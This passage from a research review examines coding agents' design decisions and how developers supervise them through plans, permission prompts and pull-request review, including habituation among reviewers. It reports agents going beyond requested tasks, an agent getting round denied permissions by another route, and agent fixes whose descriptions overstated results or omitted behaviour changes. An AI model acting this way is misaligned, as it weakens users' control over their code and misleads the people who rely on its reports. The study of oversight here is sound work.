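Existing structure probably helps as well. The Java projects that adopted agents averaged about 45,000 lines and were around six years old, so an agent had plenty of examples to follow. Canedo's agents, which chose a flat structure every time, had no existing code to work from. But Dente and colleagues also tested 20 feature requests in existing projects, and the best model, GPT-5.2, completed only 50% to 55% of them. Newer models would likely do better.

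Problems may also build up in places that Arcan doesn't check. Larsen and Moghaddam cite a study of 806 projects that adopted the AI code editor Cursor, in which He and colleagues found 30% more warnings from automated code checks and 41% more complexity. Larsen and Moghaddam suggest that agents may write more complicated code within each part of a program while respecting the boundaries between parts, though they haven't tested this. *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026), a review of research on the quality of AI-written code, describes a study of thousands of GitHub projects in which many of the problems introduced by AI-written commits remained in the latest version.

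Ghimire and Damian checked commits for violations of architectural rules, such as a ban on one folder using code from another. Commits made with agents broke such rules 0.29% of the time, compared with 0.16% for other commits. They found only 14 violations among 7,480 commits, too few to tell whether the difference is real.

Six months may be too short. Ghimire and Damian cite *SlopCodeBench*, a benchmark in which agents repeatedly extend their own code, as evidence that the structure of agents' code deteriorates faster than the structure of people's. They also cite Zhu, Tsantalis and Rigby, who found that more capable models tend to write more bloated code with more connections between its parts, even when the prompt is detailed. If that holds for current models, better test results won't necessarily come with better architecture.

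Agents sometimes change the architecture when the request gives them no reason to. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026), an analysis of 20,574 real sessions, attributes about 10% of the problems it found to agents doing more than the developer had asked. Some agents edited the code when the developer had only asked a question. Others added infrastructure or changed the architecture when given a narrow task.

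### Where the defaults hold up

Agents' defaults seem to work best when many programmers have already solved the same problem in public. The human-written libraries that Opus 5.5 narrowly beat were mature products, and few engineers could write a comparable one in four hours. The same goes for many library choices. Stripe and GitHub Actions are conventional picks that an engineer would often choose even after a day of comparing alternatives.

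Agents may also be better than human programmers at recording the shortcuts they take. For 53 of the 163 features that Fable 5 wrote itself, it named a specific product to switch to later, either in the code or in the summary. Human programmers regularly take similar shortcuts and often leave no written record.

Some evidence comes from code that has been in use for a while, but it is mixed. *Who Finishes the Job?* (2026) cites a study by Rahman and Shihab, who found that developers change agents' code less often than human code. Developers may leave code alone because it is good or because it is unimportant. When they do change agents' code, they are more often correcting a mistake than adapting the code to a new need.

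Agents' defaults are least reliable when the right answer depends on something outside the code. An agent working on the shop's invoices would probably pick a sound PDF library and give the new function a sensible interface, but it can't know whether the bookkeeper would accept an invoice without a billing address. A newly hired engineer wouldn't know either, but could ask the bookkeeper.

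## Which decisions do engineers keep for themselves?

Engineers often know things about a project that an agent can't find in the code, so they have good reason to keep some decisions. Most of them say they want to keep design. Choudhuri, Bird and colleagues (2026), in *You Shall Not Pass!*, asked developers at Microsoft where they wanted AI to play the biggest role over the next one to three years, and what they didn't want it to handle. The researchers placed 1,535 answers from 448 developers on a five-level scale:

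1. AI has no part in the task.
2. AI makes suggestions, and the developer decides and does the work.
3. AI does the work, but the result takes effect only after the developer approves it.
4. AI decides and acts unless the developer objects.
5. AI decides and acts alone.

About three-quarters of the answers were at level 3 or below. The median was level 3 for coding, testing and operations, but level 2 for design and planning. One developer wrote that AI "can support but shouldn't lead" in design, because a misunderstanding there can derail a whole project. Developers also kept more control over tasks they enjoyed and saw as part of who they are.

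The survey treated system design and coding as separate tasks, but an agent makes design decisions as it codes. A developer who firmly believes that people should do the design could still delegate the profile-picture feature as coding, and so hand over all six design decisions in it.

### What developers hand over

*From Delegation to Action Approval* asked 203 people from 25 countries about their current practice instead of their preferences. They answered in August and September 2026, and half used agents daily. The researchers recruited through social media, referrals and the paid-survey site Prolific, and discarded almost two-thirds of the 583 submissions, mostly because respondents had finished too quickly. The sample doesn't represent developers in general, and its figures are self-reported.

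Respondents gave three main reasons for working without an agent. 59% sometimes found it faster or easier to do the task themselves, 51% wanted to understand a problem deeply or practise a skill, and 38% worked alone when guiding and correcting the agent would take more effort than the task. Developers who work through a problem by hand also make the decisions in it, although none of these reasons is a wish to control the design.

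When respondents did delegate, they rated how much autonomy they gave the agent, from 1 (close supervision) to 5 (independent work). The share who answered 4 or 5 was 53% for testing, 51% for documentation, 39% for security and compliance, and 34% for planning. That order fits the preferences at Microsoft, but differences between developers explained far more of the variation in the ratings (27.6%) than differences between activities did (2.1%). Some developers closely supervised even the writing of tests, while 13% let the agent plan independently.

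The remaining 70% of the variation includes individual habits, such as trusting an agent with databases but not with page layouts, so the 2.1% may understate how much developers distinguish between kinds of work. Another possible explanation for the low figure, according to the study, is that many agents apply one set of permissions to a whole session or project. A developer who wants to supervise design closely but not tests would have to keep changing the settings.

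During a run, 57% of respondents watched the agent's output and stepped in when necessary. They stepped in mostly because of the agent's choices, such as when it had misunderstood the task or gone in the wrong direction (65%), picked a wrong or overcomplicated approach (54%), or changed more than the developer asked for (51%). Only 34% stepped in because the agent was about to run a risky command.

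Recorded sessions show a similar division of labour. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. A model read each transcript, listed the meaningful decisions and attributed each to the user or to Claude. On average, users made about 70% of planning decisions but 20% of execution decisions.

Planning here means deciding what to do, which approach to take and what counts as finished. Execution means deciding which files to change, what code to write and in which language, and which commands to run. Some design decisions are part of planning and others are part of execution. Choosing whether to store pictures on the server or with a storage service is arguably planning, while choosing to delete the old picture before receiving the new one is execution.

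The agent's real share is probably higher than these averages. The model reading the transcript could easily miss choices that neither the user nor the agent mentioned, and agents make most of those. Anthropic also excluded automated runs with no user. In addition, the averages give the choice of a variable name the same weight as the choice of a database if both are listed.

### How developers supervise an agent

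For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers in July and August 2025. Twelve of the developers worked at Microsoft, where the researchers also work. The researchers asked what the developers did before, during and after an agent's run, and found four kinds of oversight work.

Developers set limits in advance by writing instruction files, listing things the agent must never delete, or banning particular libraries. How much they did varied widely. One called the instruction file the most important asset in the project, while another had barely touched the default settings. A third couldn't choose the model because another team had set up the agent.

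Developers kept design decisions most directly by drafting plans with the agent and challenging its proposals, for instance by asking why it needed two classes (units of code that group data with the functions that use it). One developer wrote the crucial piece of code himself when the agent kept misunderstanding what was needed. Developers also divided large jobs into small ones, which left fewer details for the agent to decide. One developer had learned not to leave an agent entirely alone, because it would sometimes make an important technical decision in one part of a project, forget it, and decide differently hours later.

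**Watching the run.** Few of these developers spent much time watching the agent work. Dhanorkar and colleagues suspect they didn't need to, because the tasks were small and the agent finished quickly. Task size may also explain why the 2026 survey found so much more watching, though its respondents used newer agents and may have counted an occasional glance as watching.

The developers talked about reviewing the agent's work more than anything else. How closely they read it depended on the project. One developer read and approved every line of code that colleagues would build on, because he had to explain it in meetings. Another let the agent "run wild" on prototypes.

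Developers didn't know in advance how much detail a plan needed, and some found it hard to turn a half-formed idea into a coherent prompt. Correcting an agent in the middle of a run often failed, so one developer would stop it, rewrite the prompt and start again. Reviewing was slow, even for a change as small as a font size, because the code was unfamiliar. When a developer asked for a correction, the agent might also alter other code, so the developer had to review the whole change again.

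To keep up, the developers relied on four shortcuts:

- They treated the agent's plan as an accurate account of what it had done. This keeps attention on the main decisions, but misses any departure from the plan and any choice that the plan didn't mention.
- They took passing tests as proof that the code was correct. One argued that with good enough tests, nobody would need to read the code at all. But as Mitsui found, tests written by models often miss the decisions that a request left open.
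- They skimmed the code, the agent's explanations or a summary of the changes. One developer looked over the names and inputs of all new functions and asked whether each was necessary, which is a reasonable way to spot a bloated interface but won't reveal how the functions handle errors.
- They trusted the agent when they didn't know the subject. One developer delivered a feature in Go, a programming language he had not known a month before, after reading every line and finding that it "looked legit". Another gave the same prompt to two agents and felt more confident if they agreed.

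Of these shortcuts, trusting the agent in unfamiliar areas is the riskiest for design decisions, because the developer knows too little to think of the alternatives. Two agents may agree only because they share a default. Dhanorkar and colleagues argue that developers take shortcuts because agents produce too much for anyone to check completely, rather than out of laziness. They see the practical question as which shortcuts are safe enough.

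The study had only 17 participants, so it can show that these habits exist but not how common they are. The participants also worked at companies where the cost of running agents hardly mattered.

### Why permission prompts rarely carry design decisions

A permission prompt shows an action but not the alternatives, as with the PDF package for the shop's invoices. It may also appear after the agent has made the design decision. When the agent building the membership site asks to create a table in an SQLite database, it has already chosen SQLite, perhaps several steps earlier.

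Denying an agent's permission request doesn't necessarily reverse the choice behind it. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 practitioners and surveyed 115 more about permissions. After one interviewee refused several requests from Codex, the agent stopped asking and continued by another route. He couldn't tell whether the new route respected the limits he had meant to set. Salerno and colleagues recommend that tools let users specify whether they are denying one action or ruling out a whole approach.

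Products also differ in when they request approval. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) reports that the restricted mode of Google's Gemini CLI requests it before every action, while Codex does so only when an action would reach outside its sandbox. Devin requests approval for a plan and later for the pull request. Users of tools like Devin see fewer requests, but reviewing a plan gives them a much better chance to object to the choice of database than approving individual commands does.

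Claude Code originally asked before every file write and shell command. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*, this meant that users couldn't start a large task and walk away, and some switched the checks off. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives figures for what users did with the prompts:

- Users approved 97% of permission prompts. When Claude presented a plan, they rejected it 39% of the time.
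- As of June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule that let certain shell commands run without a prompt. Many of these rules allowed any program in a language such as Python, which in practice allows almost anything.
- 62% of users had either bypassed the checks altogether or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands.
- A quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks bypassed.

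Most prompts concern routine commands that even a careful user would allow, so an approval rate of 97% doesn't prove that people approve without reading. The lower approval rate for plans is more informative. Some rejected plans probably needed only a small change, but users evidently had opinions about what the agent proposed to build, and a plan let them object to it.

Anthropic also tested attention directly by hiring 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replacing one approval prompt with a request to run a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. This looks like habituation, in which people pay less attention after seeing many similar cases that mostly turned out well. The testers weren't working on their own projects and had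 less to lose than real users, who may refuse more often in ordinary work. Anthropic used these results to justify replacing most prompts with an automated check, which became the default for new sessions on its individual and team plans in August 2026.

People describe their own attention more favourably. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 70% said they paid close attention to permissions and 48% said they read the requests carefully. But a third admitted they had become less careful, and a fifth approved requests by default. One interviewee worried about permissions at first but stopped caring once the requests began to look alike.

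Many developers who say they review an agent's code carefully still approve some of its actions without close review. *From Delegation to Action Approval* asked developers about seven types of action, from using the internet to reading secret files. Of those who said they carefully reviewed most or all of an agent's code, 61% often approved at least one type without close review. So did 67% of the other developers, a difference that could be chance. Developers who gave agents more autonomy in planning and architecture also more often approved all seven types without close review.

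Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that newer users of Claude Code approved all actions automatically in about 20% of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. Over roughly the same range of experience, the share of turns that users interrupted rose from 5% to 9%, most commonly to supply missing technical context or a correction. Experienced users thus seem to correct the agent as it works instead of approving each action beforehand. But only very heavy users reach 750 sessions within a few months, and they may have preferred to work this way from the start.

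The agent's questions are a better way for engineers to make design decisions than its permission prompts. When Claude Code stopped work on its own, 35% of the stops were to offer the user a choice between approaches, and 11% were to get approval for an action. The questions cover only the choices that the agent identifies, and the agent also writes the options.

### Three working styles

Most of the ways developers combine these habits fall into three styles. The table shows which decisions developers using each style would leave to the agent on the profile-picture task.

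| Style | What the developer sees | What the developer can readily decide | What is left to the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve each step | One command or edit at a time | Whether to install this package or change this file | The overall approach, and choices spread over several edits |
| Approve a plan, then review the result | The proposed approach, then the diff | Storage, libraries, components and anything else in the plan | Details below the level of the plan, and departures from it that the review misses |
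| Delegate and inspect only the outcome | The working feature and the test results | Whether the feature does what it should | Nearly every design decision that the request didn't settle |

Approving each step gives developers less control over design than they might expect from what looks like the strictest style. A developer may see every line of the upload feature, but only in pieces, in the order the agent wrote them, and no single edit contains the decision to keep pictures on the server. Step-by-step approval works better for preventing damage, such as the deletion of a folder, as long as the developer is still reading the prompts after dozens of them.

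The weakness of a plan is that it lacks detail. A plan for the upload feature would probably specify where the pictures go, but not what happens to the old picture if the connection fails. The reviewer has to raise that question.

Inspecting only the outcome can be sensible for a prototype or a single-use script. On a system that other people depend on, a developer who works this way learns about the design only when something breaks or the next feature doesn't fit.

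Few developers seem to stick to one way of supervising agents. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, where respondents could pick several answers, 31% reviewed changes step by step, 52% checked the result at the end and 40% let the agent run with little monitoring. Most said they paid more attention when the work was important or risky. Deadlines had the opposite effect. One interviewee said that with three hours to deliver, they would read nothing, test the result and ship it if it worked.

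Even developers who look at the code may leave the decisions in it to the agent. Half of the respondents in *From Delegation to Action Approval* agreed that they sometimes approved an agent's code without fully understanding it, because rewriting it would take too long.

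## Do people review agents' code less carefully?

People approved each other's code without fully understanding it long before agents existed, so the useful comparison is between reviews of agents' pull requests and reviews of people's. Studies of public projects that compare the two have conflicting results. The best-supported difference is that fewer colleagues look at an agent's pull request than at a person's. It is much less clear whether those who do look are less careful.

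These studies conflict partly because none of them could observe how carefully people reviewed code. GitHub records who reviewed, commented, approved or merged, and when. A reviewer who reads a diff for an hour before clicking "approve" leaves the same record as one who clicks after five seconds. Researchers therefore count these recorded actions, and their results depend on which actions they count, in which projects and months.

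Comments are an especially doubtful measure of how carefully someone reviewed code. A reviewer may write nothing because the code is good, or write ten comments about formatting and miss a bad choice of database. A user's activity while an agent is still working can mislead in the same way. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 regular users of AI for *Looks Fine to Me*. Some described prompting and approving at length while caring only whether the final result worked.

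### How many pull requests get a human reviewer?

Duma and colleagues studied 33,596 pull requests by coding agents in GitHub projects with at least 100 stars, which are user bookmarks and a rough measure of popularity. The pull requests came from AIDev, a public dataset of over 932,000 agent pull requests on GitHub. Of those studied, 61% had no recorded review, 23% were reviewed only by AI, and 16% were reviewed with a person taking part.

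These figures are hard to interpret without a comparison, so Duma and colleagues narrowed the analysis to projects for which they also had pull requests by people. The table shows each kind of review as a share of all pull requests, calculated from their counts.

| | Agents' pull requests | People's pull requests |
|---|---|---|
| Number | 9,616 | 5,574 |
| Any recorded review | 71.1% | 65.5% |
| Reviewed only by AI | 41.0% | 34.7% |
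| At least one human reviewer | 30.1% | 30.8% |
| Reviewed only by people | 5.7% | 16.5% |

Agents' pull requests were more likely than people's to be reviewed, but the extra reviews came from AI. A person took part in reviewing 30% of the agents' pull requests (2,896 of 9,616) and 31% of people's (1,718 of 5,574).

The 61% therefore depends a lot on the kind of project. In the projects that dropped out of the comparison, about 74% of agents' pull requests had no recorded review. Many of these projects may have only one active developer. Help Net Security's *Small teams are the heaviest users of AI coding agents* (2026) describes a study by Raida and Hou of 25,264 pull requests by agents from May to July 2025. In that study, one developer usually did the reviewing alone. A lone developer has no colleague to ask for a review, and may have read the code carefully on their own computer, which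 leaves no trace on GitHub.

*Co-Modifying Application Code and Deployment Infrastructure* (2026) reports an even larger figure for a newer version of AIDev, where 79% of agents' pull requests were merged without a comment or review from anyone else. The explanation is similar, since the 79% probably describes mostly small and little-known projects. In the previous version of AIDev, only 71,677 of the 2.7 million pull requests came from projects with more than 100 stars, according to *Merged, Not Measured* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026).

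The near-equal shares in the table also have weaknesses. Duma and colleagues counted a pull request without comments as unreviewed, although a reviewer may have approved it without commenting. Their method therefore can't show whether reviewers more readily approve one group's work without comment. They also didn't adjust for the size or difficulty of the changes.

*Co-Modifying Application Code and Deployment Infrastructure* did adjust for size, tests and project popularity, and found a clear gap. Among contributors it classes as unprivileged, 82.7% of people's pull requests received an outside review, compared with 63.6% of agents'. Limiting the comparison to this group matters because maintainers, who run a project, often merge their own work without asking anybody, which lowers the average for people. When a newcomer and an agent offer similar changes to similar projects, the newcomer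 seems more likely to have a person review theirs.

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) also found less review of AI-assisted code, using more recent data from open-source AI research projects up to June 2026. It counts only formal reviews by a person other than the author. The review rate for pull requests with traces of AI was typically about 8 percentage points lower than for the rest. Weighting the figures by contributor removed the gap, so a few very active contributors may have produced most of it. Among accounts that the study calls fleet operators, the review rate fell below 30%.

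### Does the person who ran the agent count as a reviewer?

Agarwal and colleagues collected the full history of 2,860 public projects up to February 2026 and looked only at merged pull requests. In mid-2025, more than half of the agents' merged pull requests had received no human review. By early 2026, that share had fallen to between 12% and 14%, about the same as for pull requests written by people. The share of projects that merged all of their agents' pull requests without review fell from 34% in May 2025 to 13% in February 2026.

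Part of the disagreement with Duma and colleagues is due to the dates of their data. They used AIDev pull requests from popular projects, made in roughly the first seven months of 2025, when developers were still merging a lot of agents' work without examining it.

Projects also seem to choose what to leave unreviewed. In the typical project, a human reviewed almost every merged pull request, whether an agent or a person wrote it. In projects that did merge unreviewed work, the unreviewed share of agents' pull requests was 69% for tests, 41% for refactoring (reorganising code without changing what it does) and 25% for bug fixes. For people's pull requests, the share ranged from 8% to 14% depending on the type of change. Giving tests less attention is understandable because customers never run them. It is riskier if the reviewer of the next feature takes passing tests as proof that the code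 is correct, as some developers interviewed by Dhanorkar and colleagues did.

The recovery looks less impressive when authors are separated from other reviewers. Agarwal and colleagues count a pull request as reviewed even if its author is the only person in the discussion, and they treat the developer who ran the agent as the author of the agent's pull request.

| People who took part in the review | Agents' pull requests | People's pull requests |
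|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 34.5% | 30.5% |
| Only the author, or the developer who ran the agent | 40.1% | 21.5% |
| One other person | 4.6% | 18.7% |
| Several people | 20.8% | 29.3% |

The first row is higher than the 12% to 14% above because these averages cover the whole period and give a small project the same weight as a large one.

Whether agents' code gets more independent review than people's depends on whether the agent counts as the author or as a tool. If the agent is the author, the developer who ran it counts as an independent reviewer, and someone other than the author examined 65.5% of agents' pull requests, compared with 48% of people's. If the agent is a tool, that developer is checking their own work, and the share for agents falls to 25.4%, about half the share for people. Agarwal and colleagues consider both interpretations defensible.

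Both readings are partly right for design decisions. The developer who asked for profile pictures didn't choose to store them on the web server, so they can look at that choice with fresh eyes. But their request also didn't say what should happen when an upload fails, and someone who didn't think of that while writing the request may not think of it while reading the diff either.

The second interpretation fits better where review is meant to spread knowledge, as the programmers at Microsoft wanted it to. When only the developer who ran the agent reads the code, at most one person is familiar with it. Agarwal and colleagues found that reviews of agents' pull requests became more common overall, but reviews by a second person increased more slowly and only modestly.

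Projects still merge agents' pull requests faster than people's. Between May 2025 and early 2026, the median time from opening to merging rose from about 20 minutes to two or three hours for agents' pull requests, and from about five hours to eight for people's. The faster merges don't necessarily mean hastier reviews, because a developer who planned a change with an agent already knows much of what is in it, and a colleague's pull request may spend most of its time waiting for review.

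### Why do comment counts disagree?

*How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found that agents' pull requests received more comments on average than people's. But Agarwal and colleagues found that 50.2% of agents' pull requests drew no review comments, compared with 37.9% of people's, and that agents' work drew fewer comments for its size.

Both results could be true if the counts treat AI reviewers differently. The figures below are averages per pull request, calculated from Duma and colleagues' totals for projects with both human and agent authors.

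| Comments counted | Agents' pull requests | People's pull requests |
|---|---|---|
| All | 2.40 | 1.79 |
| Written by AI | 1.74 | 1.00 |
| Written by people | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| Written by people, without commands to agents and other automated tools | 0.43 | 0.74 |

Agents' pull requests receive more comments than people's when all comments are counted, but fewer when only comments written by people are counted. Anyone who uses comments as a sign of human attention therefore has to remove the automated ones first, including those that some automated reviewers post from ordinary user accounts. Duma and colleagues found 588 comments of this kind on agents' pull requests alone.

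The last row of the table is the hardest to interpret. About 26% of people's comments on agents' pull requests were commands to an agent, such as a request to fix a formatting error, compared with under 2% on people's pull requests. Duma and colleagues count these commands separately from direct review, which makes sense for routine instructions. But a reviewer who tells an agent to reuse the project's existing upload code has found a design problem, and the same comment to a colleague would count as review. The 0.43 for direct review therefore misses some careful reading, and it also includes short remarks such as "thanks" and "LGTM" ("looks good to me"), which people can write without reading the code carefully.

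The number of review rounds is also an unclear measure of how carefully people review. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which people went through 11.8% more rounds for AI-generated code than for human code. More rounds could mean that reviewers were stricter, that the code was worse, or that reviewers asked for new versions more often because asking an agent takes so little effort.

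Most changes also receive little discussion, which is easy to miss in averages. *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026) cites a study by Khelifi and colleagues in which people intervened in a smaller share of agents' pull requests than of people's. The median pull request had no comment on a specific line of code, whether an agent or a person wrote it. Code review at Google was similar a decade ago.

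### Do colleagues approve agents' code more readily?

Qi and colleagues found a low approval rate for agents' code, which suggests that reviewers weren't approving it without scrutiny. They examined what accounts other than the author's did with 1,059 pull requests by agents (almost all by Devin) and 953 by people, opened between January and June 2025 in five projects.

| | Agents' pull requests | People's pull requests |
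|---|---|---|
| Someone else reviewed or commented | 89% | 95% |
| Someone else approved | 35% | 53% |
| The project merged it after an approval | 95% | 96% |
| The project merged it without an approval | 12% | 61% |

The last row reflects who can merge. When people's pull requests were merged without approval, the author did the merging 88% of the time. Devin usually needed someone else to merge its pull requests. An agent that submits work under its own account may therefore face a barrier that many human authors don't.

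A lower approval rate isn't evidence of less careful review, because reviewers may have read the agents' code and found it worse, or they may have ignored it. An example from crewAI, an open-source tool for building AI agents, suggests that they sometimes ignored it. Devin proposed deleting two lines that duplicated some text. Two minutes later, a maintainer's account posted a comment labelled as the work of "a crew of AI Agents". Nobody approved the change, and Devin closed the pull request for inactivity after eight days. Four weeks later, a human developer proposed deleting the same two lines. Another contributor approved the change within seven minutes, and it was merged seven minutes after that.

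In crewAI, 220 of the 283 pull requests by agents have similar AI-written comments, and 162 of those have no other outside comment. The 89% in the table therefore overstates how much attention people gave them.

The five projects also differ so much that the pooled approval rates are misleading. In crewAI, someone else approved 31 of 283 pull requests by agents and 205 of 284 by people. In Airbyte, a tool for moving data between systems, the rate was higher for agents: 72 of 169, against 17 of 162 for people. Without crewAI, the pooled rates are roughly 44% for agents and 45% for people, so that one project accounts for most of the 18-point gap. Still, Qi and colleagues found a similar gap (24% for agents against 41% for people) in a separate set of 358 changes meant to make programs faster, from a much wider range of projects.

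They also ran 30 merged performance fixes by agents to check whether the code matched its description, which is a closer test of reviewers' care than counting comments. Eighteen delivered the claimed improvement, three delivered less than claimed, and nine gave no significant improvement or made the program slower. Fourteen of the 30 changed the program's behaviour in ways that weren't in the description. After one of these fixes, a rule that denied a permission to a specific role could override the permission that the role should have inherited.

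Either a reviewer had approved each change or the developer who ran the agent had merged it alone. But Qi and colleagues didn't run equivalent fixes written by people, so the result doesn't show that agents' code received worse review than people's code. They also chose fixes that were easy to run in isolation. Many of these were very small optimisations, whose gains disappear easily, so the failure rate may be higher than for agents' performance fixes in general.

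### Do reviewers relax as they gain experience?

To find out whether a reviewer's attention fades over time, researchers have to follow the same reviewers, because comparing agents' code with people's can't show this. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people in AIDev who had each reviewed at least ten pull requests from agents. Together they submitted 11,429 reviews between January and July 2025. The study put each person's reviews in order and divided them into ten equal parts, or deciles.

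| | First decile | Last decile |
|---|---|---|
| Reviews that approved the change | 27.9% | 42.4% |
| Reviews that requested changes | 11.2% | 5.6% |
| Comments on specific lines, per review | 1.01 | 0.79 |
| Words in those comments, per review | 18.6 | 13.5 |

The remaining reviews contained comments without a verdict. Between the start and end of each reviewer's record, the approval rate rose by 14.5 percentage points and the number of comments fell by 22%. The rise in approval was smaller between the first and second halves of the record, from 30.1% to 36.8%. Approval rose for 52% of reviewers, fell for 28%, and didn't change for 20%.

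The typical wait for a review also grew, from 3.9 hours in a person's first half to 13.5 hours in the second. Yu and colleagues suspect that pull requests spent longer in the queue while reviewers spent less time reading them. GitHub doesn't store reading time, so nobody can confirm this.

#### Three explanations

Yu and colleagues offer three readings of these trends.

The first is justified trust. A reviewer who has often seen an agent produce sound code has reason to expect it again, and can approve sooner without making more mistakes. The agents also received updates during 2025, so later pull requests may have been better.

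Another possible reason is workload. As agents submit more code, a backlog builds up, reviews come later, and tired reviewers approve code despite their doubts. The evidence for this is weak. Longer waits were associated with slightly more approval, but the correlation was only 0.08 and could easily be due to chance.

The third reading is habituation, which would make reviewers inspect less whether or not the code warrants less inspection. It is closely related to automation complacency, the tendency of people who supervise a reliable automated system to monitor it less. In 1948, Mackworth showed a similar lapse in people watching for rare signals, who got worse at noticing them over time. Bainbridge later described how automating routine work leaves people to supervise the automation but takes away the practice they need to step in when it fails.

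Justified trust and complacency are hard to tell apart because both start with an agent that has done well. Suppose a reviewer approves 28 of their first 100 pull requests and 42 of their last 100. If those are also the numbers that were ready to merge, the reviewer may have judged all of them correctly. If only 28 of the last 100 were ready, at least 14 of the approvals in that group were mistakes. Telling these cases apart requires a measure of the code's quality, which Yu and colleagues did not have.

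Yu and colleagues favour habituation over justified trust as the explanation for rising approval rates. They argue that reviewers with justified trust would approve more often but keep inspecting just as closely. But reviewers whose approval rate rose by more than ten percentage points wrote about half a comment less per review than before, while those whose rate stayed the same wrote about as many.

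This argument is weaker than it looks, because reviewers who have no objection to a change usually write fewer comments than those who request corrections. If agents' code improved, approvals would rise and comments would fall, even among reviewers who read every line. The drop in comments is therefore consistent with all three interpretations.

Yu and colleagues also checked simpler explanations. The median size of agents' pull requests hardly changed, so reviewers weren't just getting smaller ones. In statistical models of each reviewer, approval rose with the number of reviews the person had done and showed almost no relation to the date. But each person's review count also rises over time, so the two effects are hard to separate.

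In January 2025, reviewers approved 30.7% of agents' pull requests and 37.8% of people's in the same projects. By June, the rate for people had fallen to 29.1%, while the rate for agents had risen to about 10 percentage points above that, so these reviewers weren't becoming more lenient about everything. These figures compare groups, though, and only 26 reviewers had enough reviews in both periods for Yu and colleagues to follow them individually.

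Developers may also have learned to use agents better. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* suggests that people get better at writing requests and at choosing tasks that suit an agent. The person who reviews an agent's pull request is often the person who ran the agent, so a rise in approval could reflect this skill as well as any change in reviewing.

Reviewers seem to rely on an agent's past record. In the larger collection of performance fixes that Qi and colleagues studied, projects accepted about a third of the fixes by agents whose work they had rarely or never merged before, and 70% of those by agents with a long record there. Including tests or measurements in a pull request made no detectable difference to whether it was accepted. We would expect this if reviewers were trusting the agent more than examining the change, but it could also happen because some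 projects suit agents better.

#### What happened to the comments themselves

Two of the researchers studied the same 400 reviewers again a few months later. In *Beyond Lexical Metrics*, Yu, Liu and Zhang (2026) reasoned that habituated reviewers should write vaguer comments as well as fewer. They examined 10,104 comments on specific lines of code, measuring how varied the vocabulary was, how much information the mix of words carried, how often the comment referred to particular pieces of code, and whether it asked a question or proposed an action.

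None of the four measures showed a consistent decline. The average comment was 17.6 words long in the first decile and 17.5 in the last. Reviewers wrote fewer comments as they gained experience, but their comments were about as specific as before. The wording of individual reviewers' comments changed over time, but not in a common direction.

This makes habituation somewhat less likely but doesn't rule it out. A reviewer who has stopped reading most pull requests may still comment precisely on the few they read, and the average doesn't reflect the ones they skip because it includes only written comments. The measures also count surface features. A request to rename a specific function scores well on all of them, even if the real problem is that the function shouldn't exist. Half of the comments had 11 words or fewer, which leaves little text to measure.

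The follow-up also confirms the rise in approval but describes it as small, at about a quarter of the typical variation between reviewers in how much approval changes.

Anthropic's experiment with permission prompts is the strongest evidence that habituation affects people who supervise coding agents, because the researchers knew that testers should refuse the dangerous command. Testers had good reason to refuse it at any point in a session, but they did so less often the more prompts they had already seen. The effect may be weaker when people review diffs, which is slower and more deliberate than answering a prompt.

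Both AIDev studies end in July 2025, and agents have become much stronger since, which could change the results in either direction. When the code is better, more approvals are correct. But people are worst at spotting faults when faults are rare, so reviewers may also become less likely to notice the mistakes that remain.

### Have reviews changed where nobody uses agents?

If reviews became quicker and more lenient everywhere, that general trend would look like an effect of agents in a study that covers only projects with agents. *Does Working with AI Agents Change How Developers Code, Test, and Review?* (Awan, 2026) tested for this by comparing 669 developers in 103 projects that had adopted agents with 228 developers in projects without agent activity.

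The method is called difference-in-differences. It takes the change among developers whose projects adopted agents and subtracts the change among the others over the same period. For example, if the time from opening a pull request to its review fell by a third in both groups, the difference would be zero, and something other than adoption would probably explain the drop.

After projects adopted agents, reviews became faster, less detailed and more permissive, but Awan found the same patterns in the projects without agents. The main change Awan could link to agents was that pull request descriptions grew by 76.8%. Testing also improved somewhat, and the effort developers put into coding stayed about the same.

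This study has the best design of those here for testing whether agents cause careless review, because it is the only one with a comparison group of projects without agents. But developers in a project with no visible agent activity may still use agents and turn off the marks that show it, write code with autocomplete, or rely on AI reviewers. Both groups may therefore have used AI to different degrees, which would make the effect of agents look smaller than it is.

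Awan's result also conflicts with the fall in approval of people's pull requests that Yu and colleagues observed, since a general trend towards leniency should have raised approval. The conflict may come from the samples, because the projects were different and Yu and colleagues had few reviews of people's code towards the end of their period (only 207 in July). Alternatively, reviewers everywhere may have become quicker, while those who worked with agents came to trust agents in particular.

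Newer figures fit Awan's account. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* found that the number of human comments per thousand changed lines had fallen by mid-2026, both for pull requests with traces of AI and for those without. The researchers regard this as a sign that reviewers are paying less attention. But the number would also fall if pull requests had grown, since a reviewer who writes three comments on 200 lines may well write three on 600.

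All of these studies describe public projects, many of which depend on volunteers who have no obligation to review code. Companies can require a colleague's approval before any merge, so a developer there may not be able to merge an agent's work alone. But companies can also press their staff to produce more, which leaves more code to review. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) followed the same developers for 28 months, through a company-wide mandate and until AI tools wrote most of their code, to find out where the added work went, especially in code review.

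## Can a reviewer find a poor design decision by reading the change?

Extra review time helps only if reviewers can recognise a poor decision. Recognising a poor design decision usually requires knowing something the diff doesn't contain, such as a project rule or a function that already exists elsewhere. A reviewer without that knowledge can read every line carefully and still approve a poor decision.

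### A cache that passes its tests

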